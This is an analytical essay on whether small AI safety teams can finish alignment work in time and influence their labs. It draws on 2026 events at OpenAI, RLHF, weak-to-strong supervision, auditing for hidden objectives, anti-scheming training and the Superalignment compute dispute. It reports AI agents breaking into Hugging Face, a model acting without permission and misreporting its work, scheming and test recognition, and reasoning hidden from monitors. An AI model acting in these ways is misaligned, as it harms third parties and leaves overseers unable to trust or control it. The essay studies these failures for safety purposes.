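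The original lab could meet its deadline by hiring 200 more safety researchers or by moving 130 people from capabilities to safety. The transfer takes fewer people because each move speeds up the safety work and postpones the deadline. Safety and capabilities work would then each take just over 4.1 years. But if a rival will build the same model in four years anyway, moving people no longer postpones the deadline, and the lab needs the full 200. A lab's ratio of safety to capabilities staff is therefore a weaker guide to its chances of finishing the safety work in time when several labs are close together.

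Pachocki's November essay proposes a different way to change the deadline. Developers would commit to staying within common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. If every developer kept to the limits, even a small team would have time to finish. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it.

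The formula ignores that researchers are not interchangeable, that one good idea can remove years of serial work, and that AI systems that do research could change every number in it. Its most serious omission is that safety research sometimes has to wait for capabilities research. According to Anthropic, many of the worst problems may appear only in systems close to human level, and some safety methods work only on large models. If two of the three serial years can't begin until such a system exists, hiring 1,000 people beforehand will not make them start sooner. The lab would need to stop or slow down after the system arrives and before anyone builds a more dangerous one. A delay then would help more than an equally long one earlier.

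### What 2026 revealed about the problem

Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic acted outside their authority several times in 2026. The most conspicuous case was in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

In the essay *An Alien Mind* (6 September 2026), Pachocki regards generalisation as the fundamental challenge of alignment. A model learns how to behave in training and then has to act in other situations, which become less familiar as the model grows more capable and people give it harder work. Pachocki describes two main ways of training for alignment, each with a weakness.

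Developers can reward good behaviour during reinforcement learning, usually by having another AI score the model's actions against a written specification. This works well on average but is unreliable in situations the training did not cover. The agents that attacked Hugging Face followed a rule against manipulating people but took other actions that violated the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

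Developers can also steer a model towards the well-behaved characters and reasoning it has absorbed from human writing. Pachocki worries that enough further training on very hard goals can teach the model to distort its decent-seeming thoughts to justify whatever achieves the goal. He thinks this probably happened in recent security incidents involving another company's model. If he is right, the optimists' point about language models is weaker than it looks, because the training that makes a model most useful may undo a good starting point.

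Since nobody has a satisfactory theory of generalisation, OpenAI depends heavily on checking its models. It mainly does this by monitoring the *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise this reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything in it. Pachocki reports that this monitoring is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, which developers do have to supervise. They are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing any down.

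This safety method weakened as models became more capable, as Yudkowsky predicted such methods would. But it weakened gradually, and OpenAI detected the decline in its evaluations while the method was still useful. Pachocki hopes to repair it, partly by training monitors that also read a network's internal activity. Whether that works in time depends on serial work, because researchers have to build a new monitor and test it on each new kind of model before they can rely on it.

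Pachocki concludes, much as Kai Chen did, that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He can judge OpenAI's results far better than those of its rivals, so his conclusion is weaker evidence about the other labs. It is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial reason to prefer the opposite conclusion. The essay did not commit OpenAI to much at the time, and Abdullahi (2026) notes in *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits on AI Research* that it announced no immediate slowdown. Constantin (2026) writes in *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research* that on the same day OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 days of work by AI agents for each day of human work.

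Pachocki also reports progress, calling GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released that month, significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But in simulations by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, Astra was more likely than Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks through the software supply chain, as Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports. The two findings may be compatible, since a model can misbehave less often in general and still complete more attacks because it is better at attacking.

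OpenAI had planned to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October as a model that could handle long tasks with little human help, but shelved it in late September after it did worse on the company's own tests. The model had improved on what OpenAI calls "model laziness", the tendency to give up when a task becomes hard, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*. But it sometimes carried on without asking for permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, and failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said, "For anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

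Rewarding a model for finishing hard tasks also rewards it for getting around obstacles, some of which are limits that people set on purpose. A lab can therefore improve the alignment of one model and lose some of the gain in the next, and each new round of training requires more checking and repair. OpenAI's tests caught these faults before release, but they did not catch the flattery in GPT-4o in time.

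These results are hard to reconcile with the optimistic scenarios, in which the techniques of 2023 were already largely sufficient. It remains unclear whether the problem is of intermediate difficulty or close to the pessimistic scenarios. Zvi's *AI #195* reports that OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by 19 November, less than eight weeks after it shelved the earlier version. If the company fixed the faults properly in that time, problems of this kind belong near the easier end of the intermediate range. If it only suppressed them in the situations it tested, they could return in a more capable model, as Yudkowsky expects.

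## Whether a small team can produce results that matter

A single good idea can remove years of serial work, and the case for small safety teams depends on that possibility. The argument has three premises:

1. Important ideas often come from a few people.
2. Every lab can use a method once somebody has found it.
3. Using the method costs little compared with finding it.

If all of this is true, a small safety programme may be adequate. A dozen people could find the method, and engineers at every lab could then apply it without doing safety research themselves.

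Four results from OpenAI, Anthropic and their partners help test the argument. The number of authors on a paper is a rough guide to team size, because it leaves out the people who built the models used in the experiment and counts someone who helped for a week the same as someone who worked for two years.

### Learning from human feedback

Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and for many tasks nobody can write one down. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), six researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Christiano and Leike, found a practical way to learn the reward from people's choices. They showed a person two video clips of an AI agent, each one or two seconds long, and asked which showed the better behaviour. A neural network, the *reward model*, learned to predict the answers. The agent trained to earn a high score from this network while the person kept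 comparing new clips.

If the reward model gives two clips the total scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person prefers the first clip is

*p* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the network until these predictions fit the person's choices as well as possible.

The agents learned to play Atari games and move simulated robots, although people gave feedback on less than 1% of what they did. Most tasks took between fifteen minutes and five hours of human time. One agent learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human comparisons, although it is hard to write a reward for a backflip by hand.

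Christiano and five co-authors credit work published in 2012 and 2014 for the basic approach, and another 2012 paper for their way of asking for comparisons. Their own contribution was making the approach work with deep neural networks on much harder tasks.

Five years later, a team of 20 applied the method to GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the team hired about 40 contractors, who wrote examples of good answers and ranked the model's answers. The team trained a reward model on the rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. Contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to the original 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3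 billion parameters to the full-sized GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should come only from a supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

The final training run for the largest InstructGPT took 60 petaflop/s-days (a unit of computing work), compared with 3,640 for GPT-3. The method therefore added less than 2% to the computing work needed to train the model, though the contractors' wages were an additional cost. These figures leave out the research that produced the method, but a lab deciding whether to adopt it mostly cares about how much it adds to the work of building a model.

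Other labs adopted learning from human feedback. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, December 2023) described it as the main way of aligning current models. Anthropic's Constitutional AI also begins with a round of human feedback, and Amodei co-wrote the 2017 paper with five others. A few people found the method, rivals copied it and it was cheap to use, so all three premises hold in this case.

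InstructGPT did not solve the alignment problem, and Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that it would. It usually followed harmful instructions, and when told to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic output than GPT-3 models of the same size. Human feedback can also reward only what people notice and like. User ratings, which are a form of human feedback, helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. When every lab uses this method, they all share its weaknesses.

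### When a safety method also improves the product

Human feedback made GPT-3 more useful to customers than a hundredfold increase in size would have, so labs had a commercial reason to adopt it. Their adoption of it is therefore weak evidence that they would adopt a method that only made models safer. Ouyang and colleagues warned that labs might not use a technique with a high "alignment tax", meaning the performance a model loses when developers align it. Early versions of InstructGPT did worse than GPT-3 on several standard tests, but the team recovered most of the loss by mixing some of the original training data back in.

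OpenAI adopted a monitoring system, which is costly and does not make a model more capable, but made it compulsory only after OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face.

When a method makes models both safer and more capable, progress is hard to measure. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) examined this problem in *Safetywashing*, a paper with 12 authors that looks at safety benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. They first gave each of 26 chat models a single capability score, using the one scale along which the models' results on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning differed most. That scale accounted for about 70% of the variation. They then checked how closely the models' ranking on each safety benchmark matched their ranking on capability. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse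 on safety.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in scalable oversight research | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Knowledge of everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting attempts to get past safeguards | −31.4% |
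| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. Around half of the safety benchmarks mostly measured capability. A lab could improve its scores on these just by training a bigger model and then advertise the gain as safety progress, which Ren and colleagues call *safetywashing*.

Ren and colleagues' finding concerns benchmarks, not methods. It does not show that human feedback only made GPT-3 more capable, because Ouyang and colleagues compared models of the same size with and without the feedback. This is the right way to judge a safety team's method, though Ren and colleagues point out that researchers often stop making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. The models in their study are also now old, and a benchmark's correlation with general capabilities can change.

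The negative correlations matter most for small teams. Bigger models were more sycophantic in this sample, so labs could not expect to solve that problem by training larger ones. A team of ten has too few people to spend two years on a fault that the next model won't have, so it would do better to choose problems that persist or get worse.

### Supervising a model that knows more

Human feedback depends on people who can tell a good answer from a bad one. Burns and his 11 co-authors, who worked in OpenAI's short-lived Superalignment group, wanted to know what happens when the supervisor is less able than the model. They could not test this with people and a superhuman system, so they used two language models of different strength:

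1. They trained a small model on a task with correct answers, then had it label new examples. Some of these labels were wrong.
2. They trained a much larger model on the small model's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the larger model on correct answers, to find out how well it could do.

They measured success by the share of the gap that the larger model recovered:

(accuracy with weak labels − accuracy of the small model) / (accuracy with correct answers − accuracy of the small model).

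Suppose the small model scores 60% and the large one could reach 90%. If the large model scores 75% after learning from the small model's labels, it has recovered half of the gap.

The share could have been zero, because the training rewards the larger model for copying its teacher's mistakes. But in almost every test, the larger model did better than its teacher. On 22 language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a GPT-2-level model, which is several generations older. Burns and colleagues then changed the training to reinforce the larger model's confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the labels. That raised the share to nearly 80%.

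The results were poor on the task closest to actual alignment work, predicting which of two ChatGPT answers people would prefer. The larger model usually recovered only about 10% of the performance gap on that task, and almost none of it on chess puzzles with the weakest teachers. No single remedy worked on every kind of task, and Burns and colleagues called their methods proofs of concept that they would not recommend using in practice.

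Even the good results may not hold for stronger systems. A future model may be excellent at predicting what people will say, so it could imitate human errors more easily than GPT-4 imitated a small model's. The language tasks may also have been too easy, because GPT-4's training data probably included similar questions and answers, but it could not have included examples of superhuman work. Burns and colleagues raise both problems themselves, and these problems suggest that the experiment makes alignment look easier than it will be.

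Later theory has clarified where the limits come from. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, the stronger model outperforms its teacher by at least the amount on which the two disagree. The main limits are the teacher's quality and the training objective. The stronger model can also learn the teacher's errors if it trains for too long. Burns and colleagues had observed this when the gap between the models was large. Accuracy rose, then fell before the model had gone through the data once. They could find the best moment to stop only by checking against correct answers, which nobody would have for work beyond human ability.

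A dozen people produced an experiment that every lab could reuse, though it didn't solve the alignment problem. Anyone can repeat it quickly with two models and no human volunteers. The gains on language tasks are also open to the objection that they advance capability, since any product team could use a technique that gets more accurate answers from a model with cheap labels.

### Finding a hidden objective

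In an *auditing game*, researchers give a model a secret fault and ask other people to find it. In one that Anthropic ran in March 2025, Samuel Marks and more than ten co-authors trained a model to exploit flaws in its reward signal and to conceal this. Four teams that did not know the fault then investigated the model. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three teams found it.

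Three successes out of four is encouraging, but the sample is tiny. A standard 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. Researchers can't enlarge the sample by playing again with the same players, because they now know the answer.

Sheshadri and colleagues got round this by replacing the human players with an AI agent, Claude Haiku 4.5. They chose 14 hidden behaviours, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's interests. They instilled each behaviour in two ways and trained the models not to confess in two ways, which gave 56 models to investigate. The agent questioned each model and made ten guesses at its hidden behaviour, and the researchers counted a success if any guess was right.

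The agent succeeded 35.5% of the time with an ordinary chat interface and 58% with the best additional tool. Success depended heavily on how the researchers had made the model. Averaged over all the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3% of investigations of the easiest type of model and 22.2% of investigations of the hardest. On the hardest type, no tool improved on plain conversation by more than 2.1 percentage points. Tools that read a model's internal activity did worse than the best methods of questioning, although one might expect them to be harder to deceive.

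One technique from the 2025 game shows that reusing a method can take a lot of work. Marks's team had the model write the user's next message instead of a reply, which can reveal what kind of conversations it saw in training. When Sheshadri and colleagues gave their agent this technique unchanged, it made no real difference. After they added a second model to generate many varied prompts for it, the success rate rose to 53.2%. In one case, the improved tool led the model to invent users who worked at Anthropic. The agent followed this clue and found that the model gave Anthropic's researchers only praise.

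AuditBench had 11 authors. Five were at Anthropic, and the other six came from Anthropic's fellowship programme, the MATS training programme, or the University of Freiburg. A small group of mostly junior or visiting researchers can evidently do useful work of this kind.

But an audit only finds a fault. After the three teams found the hidden objective, somebody would still have had to remove it and show that it was gone. Finding a fault can be valuable even without a fix, since a lab can decide not to release the model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra. Safety then depends on the lab's willingness to hold the model back, possibly for a long time.

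The implanted faults may also be easier to find than real ones. Sheshadri and colleagues deliberately trained a single behaviour into each model, and such narrow training tends to leave clear traces inside a network. A bad tendency that develops over months of ordinary training may be more diffuse. But Haiku 4.5 is a small model, and a stronger investigator would probably have found more.

### Training a model not to scheme

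Apollo Research and OpenAI tried to correct *scheming*, in which an AI system covertly pursues a goal its developers did not intend, as well as detect it. In September 2025 they reported on a training method in which a model reads rules against scheming and reasons about them before it acts. They wanted the model to follow the principles behind the rules instead of merely learning to avoid detection.

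The researchers then tested the models in situations unlike those they were trained on. According to Digital Watch's *Researchers for OpenAI and Apollo find scheming behaviour in frontier AI models*, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for OpenAI's o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for the smaller o4-mini. Both rates fell about thirtyfold, though a few serious failures remained.

However, the models often realised that they were being tested. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer ensure genuine AI alignment* reports that the researchers showed that this awareness partly caused the lower rates. Some of the improvement may therefore have occurred only because the models knew they were being tested.

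A calculation with invented numbers gives an idea of how much test recognition could distort the results. Suppose a model never schemes in tests it recognises, and schemes in about 16% of those it does not. If it recognises one test in five, researchers will measure a scheming rate of 13%. Suppose that after the training it recognises four tests in five, and researchers measure 0.4%. The rate in unrecognised tests would then be 2%, so the true improvement would be about eightfold, not thirtyfold. For the training to have had no effect on the rate in unrecognised tests, the model would have to recognise more than 97% of tests afterwards. The training probably did reduce scheming, but by less than the published figures suggest.

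Researchers can't simply correct for this, because they don't know how often a model recognises a test. They can count how often its written reasoning mentions that it might be in a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The problem has grown since 2025. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models 746 transcripts, some from safety and capability tests and some from real use, and asked them which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the weakest models would pick out the test about 76% of the time and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, 89%, compared with 50% by chance. The newest model did best within each of the three commercial families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

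Li and colleagues measured whether models can spot a test when asked, not whether they think about it unprompted. But in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), researchers could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six models they examined.

To show that its fix works on a newer model, a team therefore has to design more convincing tests, and then do so again for the next model. The anti-scheming study also relied on reading the models' chain of thought to find out why they acted as they did. Pachocki has since reported that this kind of evidence is becoming less reliable at OpenAI. Even if the training is easy to repeat, checking it may take more work with each generation.

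### Which premises survive

The claim that a few people can produce important ideas is well supported. Six authors made human feedback practical, 12 devised the weak-to-strong experiment, and 11 built AuditBench. But these are remembered successes, and they don't show how many equally small teams found nothing.

If breakthroughs come from small teams, that is also a reason for a lab to fund many of them, which would make for a large safety programme. Suppose that a small team has a one-in-ten chance each year of finding the idea that matters. Over four years, one team has a 34% chance of success, while ten teams working independently have a more than 98% chance that at least one succeeds. The advantage shrinks if all ten pursue the same approach.

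The evidence mostly supports the claim that every lab can use a method once somebody has found it. Competitors copied human feedback, and later researchers reused the weak-to-strong experiment and the techniques from the auditing game. But of these methods, only human feedback clearly spread through the whole industry, and it also made products better. Labs may be slower to adopt a method that costs them money or reduces performance.

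The weakest claim is that using a method takes few resources. This was true of the computing power for InstructGPT, but it is much less true of audits, whose tools need adapting and work on some models but not others, or of anti-scheming training, which researchers have to verify afresh on every new model. This recurring work also suits a small team poorly, because much of it can be done in parallel and it grows with the number of models a lab trains.

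A small programme can therefore make progress, but these results do not show that one would be adequate. Human feedback spread quickly because contractors could read two answers and see which was better. No small team has yet found a method whose success is that easy to confirm when the system is more capable than the people checking it.

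## Whether a small team can change what its company does

Safety researchers who find a good method can't put it into a lab's models on their own. They need computing power, access to the models, and managers who will listen when they ask for a change or a delay. The people who grant these things are usually also responsible for building and selling more capable models.

### Ten people on the inside

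Buck Shlegeris, who studies AI control at Redwood Research, asked how much a handful of employees could do at a company that did not much care about the danger. His essay *Ten people on the inside* (January 2025) distinguishes four situations in which people might have to deal with misaligned AI:

- The developer requires a safety case. Shlegeris usually takes this to mean a chance below 1 percent that its AI systems escape in their first year of use, and below 5 percent if they try fairly hard to subvert the safeguards. He doubts that competition will let developers keep to this standard.
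- The developer is reasonable but rushed. It wants to be careful, but has too little time to install safeguards properly or to err on the side of caution.
- The developer is rushed and unreasonable. It is bad at safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- The developer is in a war for survival. Its leaders fear defeat as much as an AI takeover, so they accept far greater risks.

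Shlegeris focuses on the rushed and unreasonable developer. He imagines ten people there who are seriously worried about a catastrophe from misalignment. Their company claims to care about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment seriously. Like many start-ups, it lets employees start their own projects, so the ten can install some safeguards. But they have little political capital and keep their jobs only because leaving them alone is less trouble than firing them.

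This limits what they can ask for. Their projects have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes imagines the team having 3 percent of the company's computing power. The projects also have to make almost no work for anyone else, because managers will remove a safeguard that slows another team down. The ten can run something complicated if they handle all the complexity themselves, but whatever they ask of colleagues has to be very simple.

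Within these limits, Shlegeris thinks they could attempt the same kinds of work as researchers at a careful lab. They could collect concrete evidence of danger, which might make the company more willing to act. They could install safeguards that make an escape or another disaster less likely. They could also do alignment research to produce a model that people could trust to make some of their decisions. Outsiders could help, since far more people who worry about AI catastrophe would work outside the company than inside it. If the careless company led the field, its more careful rivals might do the most good by developing safety methods that it could adopt. Shlegeris concludes that ten people are much better than none and could reduce the risk substantially if they were very thoughtful.

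Several readers found this too optimistic. One, Zac, thought that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources such employees would have. Another, Rohin, argued from experience at Google that almost anything useful disturbs someone else's work. Large companies run complicated systems under many constraints, and even asking a busy colleague for information takes up their time.

Rohin also doubted that the team would get computing power in proportion to its size. Ten people among a thousand researchers are 1 percent of the research staff, but he estimated that they would get about 0.3 percent of the computing power, because their work needs less of it than training large models does and because the company values that work less. He still thought that they could do useful research with this amount, and that one feasible safeguard was to monitor AI agents inside the company by checking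 their actions afterwards, without making anyone wait for approval.

At the 20 percent monitoring overhead that Constantin reported for OpenAI, a team with 3 percent of a lab's computing power could monitor activity that uses 15 percent of the lab's total, while a team with 0.3 percent could monitor activity that uses 1.5 percent. Either team would have nothing left for research unless it built a monitor that used less computing power.

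Defenders of the scenario accepted that at least some of the ten would need unusual drive and political skill. Rohin thought ten well-chosen people might achieve something, but ten safety researchers picked at random probably would not. Other readers pointed out that the company might stop its teams from sharing information, or stop hiring people who worry about misalignment. Once AI systems did most of the labour, the company might also restrict its most advanced project to a small trusted group without any of the ten.

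If ten people can do some good, each has a reason to stay. Shlegeris usually advises worried employees against leaving a company with very few safety staff, though his advice depends on their skills. He makes an exception for Anthropic, where many people will already try to install reasonable safeguards and one more adds much less. Working there could still make sense for someone whose research other labs could use. In his experience, most people who left a leading lab over its lack of caution did so because they found the job very unpleasant and thought their research would go better elsewhere.

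His advice is good only for people who can get something done. Someone whose proposals always fail might achieve more at another organisation, and is usually a better judge of the prospects than an outside adviser. Influence is also of little use to a team that does not know which policies to ask for. A former OpenAI employee, who had left partly out of distrust of the company's leaders, said in the discussion that it was really hard to know which safety policies a lab should adopt at this stage. Many of the policies that safety staff had pushed for, including this person's own, had been useful mainly as signals of commitment.

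### Superalignment and the 20 percent

OpenAI's Superalignment team nominally had far more support than Shlegeris's ten employees. *Introducing Superalignment* (5 July 2023) named the team's leaders as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment. They aimed to solve the core technical challenges of aligning superintelligence within four years. A solution had to include evidence and arguments that convinced other machine learning and safety researchers. They planned to build an automated researcher about as capable as a person, then use vast amounts of computing power to expand that researcher's work, so the team needed more computing power than most safety teams.

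OpenAI promised 20 percent of the computing power it had "secured to date", but described the recipient in two ways in its announcement. In the subtitle, it introduced the new team and dedicated the 20 percent "to this effort". Further down, it dedicated the same amount, over the next four years, to "solving the problem of superintelligence alignment", and said it expected many teams to contribute. Someone who read only the subtitle would probably have expected the new team to receive the full 20 percent.

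Journalists and commentators simplified the promise in different ways. The South China Morning Post wrote of the computing power OpenAI "has secured over the next four years", which could include chips it had not yet bought. Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, left out the words "to date" and wrote that the company had pledged 20 percent of its computing resources to the team.

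When US senators asked about the pledge in 2024, OpenAI replied that it had promised at least 20 percent of the computing resources it had secured to "AI safety over a multi-year period". It wrote that the promise had always covered safety efforts across the company. The 2023 announcement supports OpenAI's claim that other teams could share the computing power. It gives weaker support for the broad term "AI safety", because OpenAI had described the new team's work as an addition to its existing efforts on misuse, bias and the safety of current models. OpenAI also replaced the announcement's "four years" with an unspecified number of years.

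By then the team no longer existed. In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cited half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who all said it had never received anything close to 20 percent. OpenAI reviewed its computing budgets every quarter, and researchers could ask for extra "flex" capacity between reviews. Executives routinely refused the team's requests. Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, told the team about the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, was among those involved in the decisions. Neither they nor OpenAI answered Kahn's questions.

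The sources were anonymous, and Kahn gives no figure for how much compute the team received. But Leike had said publicly when he resigned that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute". The team published its weak-to-strong experiment, but one source said the shortage had held back its more ambitious ideas.

According to one source, nobody had told the team how OpenAI would calculate the 20 percent. It could have meant 20 percent in each of the four years, 5 percent a year, or 1 or 2 percent a year at first and most of the total in the fourth. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had secured 10,000 identical chips by July 2023. The table shows what it would have owed the team ten months later, by May 2024. A chip-year is one chip running for a year.

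| Schedule | Due after ten months | Due after four years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% in each year | 1,667 chip-years | 8,000 chip-years |
| 5% in each year | 417 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |
| 1% in each of three years, then 17% | 83 chip-years | 2,000 chip-years |

A team that had received 100 chip-years would have had 6 percent of what it was owed under the schedule in the top row, and more than it was owed under the one in the bottom row. Kahn's sources therefore establish that OpenAI broke its word only if it had promised this particular team a steady share. Otherwise the company could answer that it had until July 2027. That would be a poor defence of the research plan, though, because much of the work was probably serial, and chips that arrive in the fourth year can't run experiments that the second year's work depends on.

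The team's leaders had also lost influence inside OpenAI. In November 2023 Sutskever, then a board member, voted to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. The staff rebelled and Altman returned. Sutskever gave up his board seat and never came back to work. Five of Kahn's sources said that the team's trouble with computing power grew worse after this, and that it had lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments about its budget. One source disagreed, saying that the trouble had existed from the start.

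If the shortage became serious only after November, the team's access to computing power had depended on the standing of one man, a co-founder and the chief scientist. If the shortage began earlier, even he could not get the team what the company had publicly promised. Either way, it is harder to believe that ten employees without such an ally would be given 3 percent. But Superalignment's basic research needed more resources than the safeguards Shlegeris has in mind, so the team is a poor test of whether employees could get those safeguards adopted.

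Sutskever and Leike left in May 2024. OpenAI then told the about 25 remaining members that it was closing the team and moving them to other jobs in the company.

Salib, a law professor, concluded that OpenAI had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He rejects the idea that the team had become unnecessary, either because OpenAI had solved the problem or because it had realised that it would never build such dangerous systems. In that case, he argues, both leaders could have moved to equally prestigious work on capabilities instead of leaving. He also argues that ten months was far too short a time for a change of opinion inside the company to justify closing a team that OpenAI had called vital. He thinks safety researchers would give up jobs at the leading lab only if it had clearly abandoned its support for their work.

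That argument is too strong. People also leave because a job has become unpleasant or because they expect to do better research elsewhere, as Shlegeris found, and Sutskever had been on the losing side of a fight for control of the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a new approach that put much more emphasis on testing models in development than on theories about future ones. They may have been sincere. The new approach would explain why they no longer wanted the team's programme, but not why OpenAI had refused the team computing power while the public pledge still stood.

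The departures continued. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned in April, estimated that the number of people at OpenAI working on AGI safety had fallen from about 30 to about 16. Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, lists several who had left, including Collin Burns, first author of the weak-to-strong paper, and John Schulman, a co-founder. Kokotajlo was by then an outside critic, though he still had friends at the company, and his figures exclude people who worked on the safety of existing models. Some of those who stayed had moved to teams that let them continue similar projects, so part of the research continued after Superalignment ended, but with many fewer people.

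### Separate teams and merged ones

OpenAI has since closed or reorganised several other groups whose names suggest safety work. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* reports that the AGI Readiness team ended in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned. In February 2026 OpenAI closed its Mission Alignment team. According to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*, the company moved the team's seven employees elsewhere and gave its leader, Joshua Achiam, the title "chief futurist".

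OpenAI created its Mission Alignment team in September 2024 to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, which included explaining that mission to the public and to its own staff. The Next Web calls the team the successor to Superalignment, but the two had different purposes. The "alignment" in Mission Alignment did not refer to alignment research, so the team's closure is weak evidence of how much of that research OpenAI was doing.

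OpenAI reorganised its safety teams in July 2026. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026) quotes a memo in which Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the teams would now report to Mia Glaese. Glaese, previously head of alignment and a vice president of research, became vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis, reporting to Glaese. Chen said that OpenAI was training models faster and releasing them more often, which made safety work harder to coordinate. He wanted safety work to have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

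A month later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had also disbanded its Preparedness team, which assessed whether models could cause catastrophic harm and designed ways to contain them. OpenAI denied this in a statement to ETV Bharat (*OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026), which described separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical risks, and for AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) had originally reported that these people worked inside the teams that ship products. If OpenAI's description is right, they answer to the head of safety, though she answers to a research executive. Much of the remaining dispute is about whether this arrangement still counts as a team.

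People who want a separate safety organisation fear losing an independent voice. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI’s head of ethics just quit* describes an independent team as a counterweight to the people working to make models more capable. An executive who runs both research and safety has to weigh a worrying test result against her own department's schedule, and she may decide without anyone above her hearing of it. If research and safety report separately, a serious disagreement is more likely to reach the chief executive or the board. Regulators and employees also know whom to hold responsible when a named team makes the decision.

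Supporters of merging safety and research teams expect safety staff to influence decisions sooner. If reviewers first see a model shortly before launch, its developers have already made most of the choices that shaped it. A central team can also end up collecting colleagues' warnings that nobody acts on. Superalignment's history gives this view some support, because the team had its own name, leaders and goal, but other executives controlled the chips. An executive in charge of both research and safety can move computing power to safety without persuading a rival department, though she can move it back just as easily.

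Alignment researchers benefit from working beside the model's developers because they need the same models, training data and hardware. The people who decide whether a model is safe enough to release need independence, since they may have to overrule the head of research. A lab could put its alignment researchers in the research department and have its reviewers report to someone else.

OpenAI has adopted parts of such a system. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, says that a model must pass one safety review before it moves from research to employee use and another before public release. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. The word "may" leaves open which decisions must go beyond the people who run research and safety.

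Safety concerns have influenced OpenAI's decisions since the merger. The company slowed its training in August and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September, both after safety had moved under Glaese, so the new structure did not prevent it from holding back. But those decisions followed the attack on Hugging Face, when politicians and journalists were watching closely. California later sued OpenAI over that attack and dozens of other incidents. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the state's allegation of a culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability". OpenAI's behaviour in a quieter period, when a delay would win it little credit, would be better evidence of the safety staff's influence.

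They will also have to manage without several experienced leaders. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) reports that Sandhini Agarwal, who had led safety teams, left in July. Achiam and the head of ethics, Chloé Bakalar, had left by mid-August. Axios also cites a Wired report that the reorganisation of the teams responsible for aligning the most powerful models was messy. As Tom's Guide points out, people leave companies for many reasons, and these departures do not prove a shared complaint. The new leaders may be just as good, but they will usually need time to build the kind of personal influence that Superalignment lost when Sutskever left.

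### What makes a pledge checkable

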